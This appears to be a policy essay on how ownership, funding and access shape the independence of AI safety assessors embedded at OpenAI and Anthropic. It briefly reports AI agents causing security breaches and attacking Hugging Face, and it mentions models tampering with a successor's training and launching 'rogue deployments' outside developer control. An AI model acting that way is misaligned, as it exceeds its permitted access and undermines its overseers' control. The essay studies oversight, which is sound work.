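In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI. Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times, and OpenAI explored buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't bought.

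Anthropic partly owns Goodfire, which is examining the models of Anthropic's rival OpenAI. On November 16, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four embedded assessors, outside groups whose researchers work inside a lab and see material it doesn't publish. The others are METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers; and Transluce, a nonprofit that investigates how models behave.

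Goodfire now has ties to both Anthropic and OpenAI that could bias it in opposite directions. Anthropic, as an investor, might welcome findings that embarrass OpenAI, while OpenAI can decide whether to invite Goodfire back. If Anthropic's stake is as small as it seems, wanting to keep working with OpenAI probably influences Goodfire more.

Goodfire's job is to monitor training runs, find faults and help make the models behave as intended. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz writes that this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI." A contractor in this position has good reason to be honest with its customer, who can't fix faults it doesn't know about, but much less reason to tell the public that the customer's models are unsafe.

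Anthropic's stake in Goodfire was public, and Goodfire still advertised Anthropic as a backer on its website in late 2025. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but the passage Mowshowitz quotes from it about Goodfire's role doesn't mention Anthropic. Someone who reads only Goodfire's findings won't know about the stake unless Goodfire mentions it there too.

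### What OpenAI's assessors can publish

OpenAI can redact confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication. Its earlier contracts with outside testers were stricter. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes excerpts from those contracts, which required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. The contracts also treated the testers' own work and the terms of the agreement as confidential, so a tester couldn't freely tell readers what restrictions it had accepted.

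OpenAI offered to pay all of these testers in cash or in credits for its models, and some declined. It promised that no payment would depend on the result. That removes the most direct incentive to favor OpenAI, but a tester could still favor it in the hope of being hired again.

The new assessors can disclose much more about their terms. Transluce, a nonprofit, explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can read it in advance and request redactions. Transluce plans to report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

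Another restriction may keep more from the public. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, often long before a release. A model might, for example, tamper with the training of its successor. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with some authority over OpenAI will see them even if the public doesn't.

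Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement that places six Apollo staff inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may redact evidence but can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

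Critics doubt that the assessors will see enough. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

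By December 4, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo considers these limits, which OpenAI could impose without owning shares in Apollo, too narrow for a credible embedded assessment.

### METR at Anthropic

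Anthropic gave broader access to METR, a nonprofit in which it can't buy a stake. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. METR has historically declined payment from AI companies but accepted free use of their models and computing credits.

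METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it thought publication could help other developers speed up. That safety concern is reasonable, but withholding the evidence also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. Readers have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see.

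METR nevertheless criticized its host, saying that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Earlier in the year, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had also concluded that AI models at four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments", in which a model runs without its developer's permission and pursues its own goals. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and approved which non-public information it could disclose. The podcast host Robert Wiblin names them as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic.

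METR depended on the labs for access but still published bad news. However, the labs' control over confidential information limited how much of the evidence readers could check.

### A large stake, a purchase and a paid benchmark

Meta's deal with Scale AI shows how a large stake can damage an assessor's business. Scale mainly supplied the human-labeled data that labs use to train models, but it also ranked models on public leaderboards and helped create Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of AI. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Reuters reported within days that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. OpenAI also wound down its work with Scale, but said it had begun to do so before the deal.

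Scale's customers had reason to worry that Meta would learn what they were training their models to do. Scale promised to protect their data and remain independent, and there is no public evidence that it changed its rankings to favor Meta. It still lost business, because a lab that shares secrets with a supplier has to trust the supplier's owners as well as its staff.

Goodfire sees material at least as sensitive when it examines the inside of OpenAI's models. OpenAI evidently thought that Anthropic's stake was small enough, or the safeguards against leaks good enough, to give Goodfire access. It might well have refused if Anthropic had owned 49%.

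A lab can also buy a testing company outright. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, whose open-source software lets developers attack their own AI applications to find security holes. The software also works with other companies' models. OpenAI said it would keep the software open source, so outsiders could still inspect the code, copy it and run the tests. But the people who decide which attacks to add would work for a lab whose models the software tests.

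OpenAI gained influence over FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by paying for it. Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark, released it in November 2024 without revealing OpenAI's role. Epoch disclosed the funding on December 20, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model and the model's FrontierMath score of about 25%. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, although Epoch said the company had agreed verbally not to train on them.

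Epoch later said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 launch, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for openness. In April 2025 it tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released and published a score of about 10%. OpenAI had reported a higher score, but it had tested an earlier version, probably with more computing power, so the difference had an innocent explanation. Still, Epoch published a result that made its funder look worse.

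The table compares the five arrangements, with a dash where the answer is unknown.

| Assessor and lab | Who owns the assessor | Who pays | Who grants access | Who can limit publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire and OpenAI | Mostly founders, staff and venture investors; Anthropic has a small stake | – | OpenAI | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Scale AI and Meta | Meta owns 49%, without votes | Customers, including Meta | Each model's developer | – |
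| Promptfoo and OpenAI | OpenAI, under the purchase | OpenAI | Users test their own applications | OpenAI, as owner |
| METR and Anthropic | Nobody, as it is a nonprofit | Donors | Anthropic | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Epoch AI and OpenAI (FrontierMath) | Nobody, as it is a nonprofit | OpenAI paid for the problems | Each model's developer | OpenAI's contract delayed disclosure of its funding |

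### Does ownership matter more than access?

A small stake seems to affect what the public learns less than control over access does. A shareholder with less than 1% of a company can't stop it from publishing a report, but a lab that provides the models can narrow the work, remove evidence or decline to renew the arrangement. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027, and any assessor hoping to be invited back has a reason to avoid a dispute over its first report. Transluce's promise to publish refused requests for access is a useful safeguard because it would make some of this pressure visible.

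Scale's experience suggests, however, that once a lab owns nearly half of an assessor, other labs may refuse to work with it, whatever the assessor promises. The assessor might still examine its owner's models, but that lab would then control both its access to them and a large part of its shares. An outside group that is refused access can at least complain publicly without hurting its own investor.

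The evidence for this ranking is thin. It comes from a few arrangements, most of them less than two years old. The assessors with the best records of criticism are also the ones that chose to remain nonprofits. METR's staff care about independence, and that may explain both why it publishes unwelcome findings and why it declines the labs' money.

### What lab money can buy

Safety research can be too expensive for most charities to fund. Goodfire raised $59 million by late 2025 and another $150 million in February 2026, and soon afterward published work on recording the internal activity of a model with a trillion weights. Anthropic reportedly contributed $1 million, less than half a percent of the $209 million total, so its association with Goodfire may have helped the company more than its money did.

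Labs can also offer access to their models, records and staff, which no charity can. This access can improve a lab's own methods. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, it asked outside assessors to review how it had estimated the harm somebody could do by retraining the models. According to OpenAI, the review took several weeks and led it to change its procedure. OpenAI also published its reasons for rejecting some of the recommendations. Few outside groups have the computing equipment and expertise to repeat the experiments themselves.

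But a lab can provide this help without owning shares. OpenAI opened its systems to Transluce, which has no shareholders, as Anthropic did for METR. A stake might make a lab more willing to share secrets with a startup, but none of these cases shows that it did.

The use of embedded assessors is a safety norm, and it spread between competitors. Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. His promise followed public alarm over an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI also presents its program as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. Competition, bad publicity and government pressure explain the spread better than investment does. The program OpenAI put in place was also weaker than the one Altman had promised.

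### Does funding change what researchers study and find?

A lab could influence safety research by choosing which questions to fund, even without altering any results. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024) compared about 680,000 papers by companies that held AI patents with about 5.3 million from 100 leading American universities, all published between 2010 and 2022. It used keywords, a trained classifier and a language model to identify research on AI's ethical, social and legal effects.

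Only 34.5% of the companies that published AI research had published any on responsible AI. Their papers covered a narrower range of subjects than universities' papers, with less attention to moral considerations and environmental concerns. Companies' patents rarely cited research on responsible AI, which suggests that it had little influence on their products. However, some leading companies published about as much research on responsible AI as elite universities.

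These figures cover only companies' own research, and companies may fund different work elsewhere. The data also end in 2022, before most of today's safety evaluators existed. But a lab may well have similar preferences when it chooses a startup to back. Interpretability is attractive because it helps engineers improve a product as well as find dangers in it, and Goodfire sells it for both purposes. A group that investigated labs' lobbying would have less to sell them and would probably find it harder to attract their investment.

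There is little direct evidence on whether lab money changes the findings of AI safety research. Medical researchers have studied the same problem for much longer. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) pooled comparisons of industry-sponsored drug and device studies with studies funded by other sources. The industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favorable results on effectiveness and 34% more likely to reach favorable conclusions. Companies may sponsor studies they expect to succeed, which could explain part of the gap.

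The medical results are a reason for concern, but the effect may not be the same size in AI. Other researchers can often repeat a test on a released model within days, so they can fairly easily expose a result that is too flattering. They can't repeat tests on a lab's internal models, so any bias would be hardest to detect in work on those models, which OpenAI has restricted Transluce from publishing.

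Goodfire's talks with OpenAI show how acquisitions could leave the field with fewer independent critics, even if no researcher softens a finding. A price of more than $5 billion would have been about four times Goodfire's valuation in February, and few founders or investors would refuse that much. Researchers who join a lab through an acquisition normally need its permission to publish, so the public would hear less from them. They might still do more good inside the lab, where they would have better access and more authority to fix the problems they find.

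### Disclosure, shared funding and limits on ownership

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and parts of it are already in use. Transluce will describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. A full disclosure would list shares, payments, credits, and any refused access or redactions. It should also cover staff ties, because the field is small. Goodfire's team, for example, has included Lee Sharkey, a co-founder of Apollo. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a finding, but it doesn't give the assessor more freedom.

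AVERI, an AI auditing organization, takes no cash from frontier AI companies or their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). It accepts credits from six companies, including Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. Credits probably create less dependence than cash would, because an evaluator can't pay salaries with them. But credits can still be hard to replace if a large test needs more computing than the evaluator can afford.

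**Pooled funding** would let labs pay for evaluations without choosing their own evaluators. AVERI's Miles Brundage has raised it as one way to finance audits on a larger scale. If an evaluator needs $10 million a year and one lab pays all of it, that lab can close the evaluator by withdrawing. If five labs pay equally into a fund that an independent board distributes, the evaluator loses at most $2 million when one lab withdraws, and a legal duty to contribute would prevent even that loss. But the labs could still refuse access, and all five might prefer an evaluator that plays down a danger they have in common.

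A cap on labs' stakes in safety companies would mainly prevent deals like Meta's with Scale. A 5% limit would probably have allowed Anthropic's investment in Goodfire, and it would not have affected METR's redactions or the secrecy over FrontierMath. A cap could also make it harder for startups to raise money. Venture investors often expect to profit when a larger company buys a startup, and excluding the richest buyers would lower the price a startup could sell for. A lawmaker might accept that drawback for companies that certify models' safety but not for every company that sells testing software.

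None of these measures guarantees access. Carly Tryens, writing on AVERI's site, argues that policymakers should require deep and secure access for auditors. She favors enclaves, which are protected computing environments where auditors can examine sensitive material but not freely remove it. Enclaves would weaken a lab's best argument for keeping auditors out and make a competitor's small stake in the auditor less of a threat. A lab could still object to what the auditor wants to publish, so a law on access would also need to specify who decides which findings stay secret.
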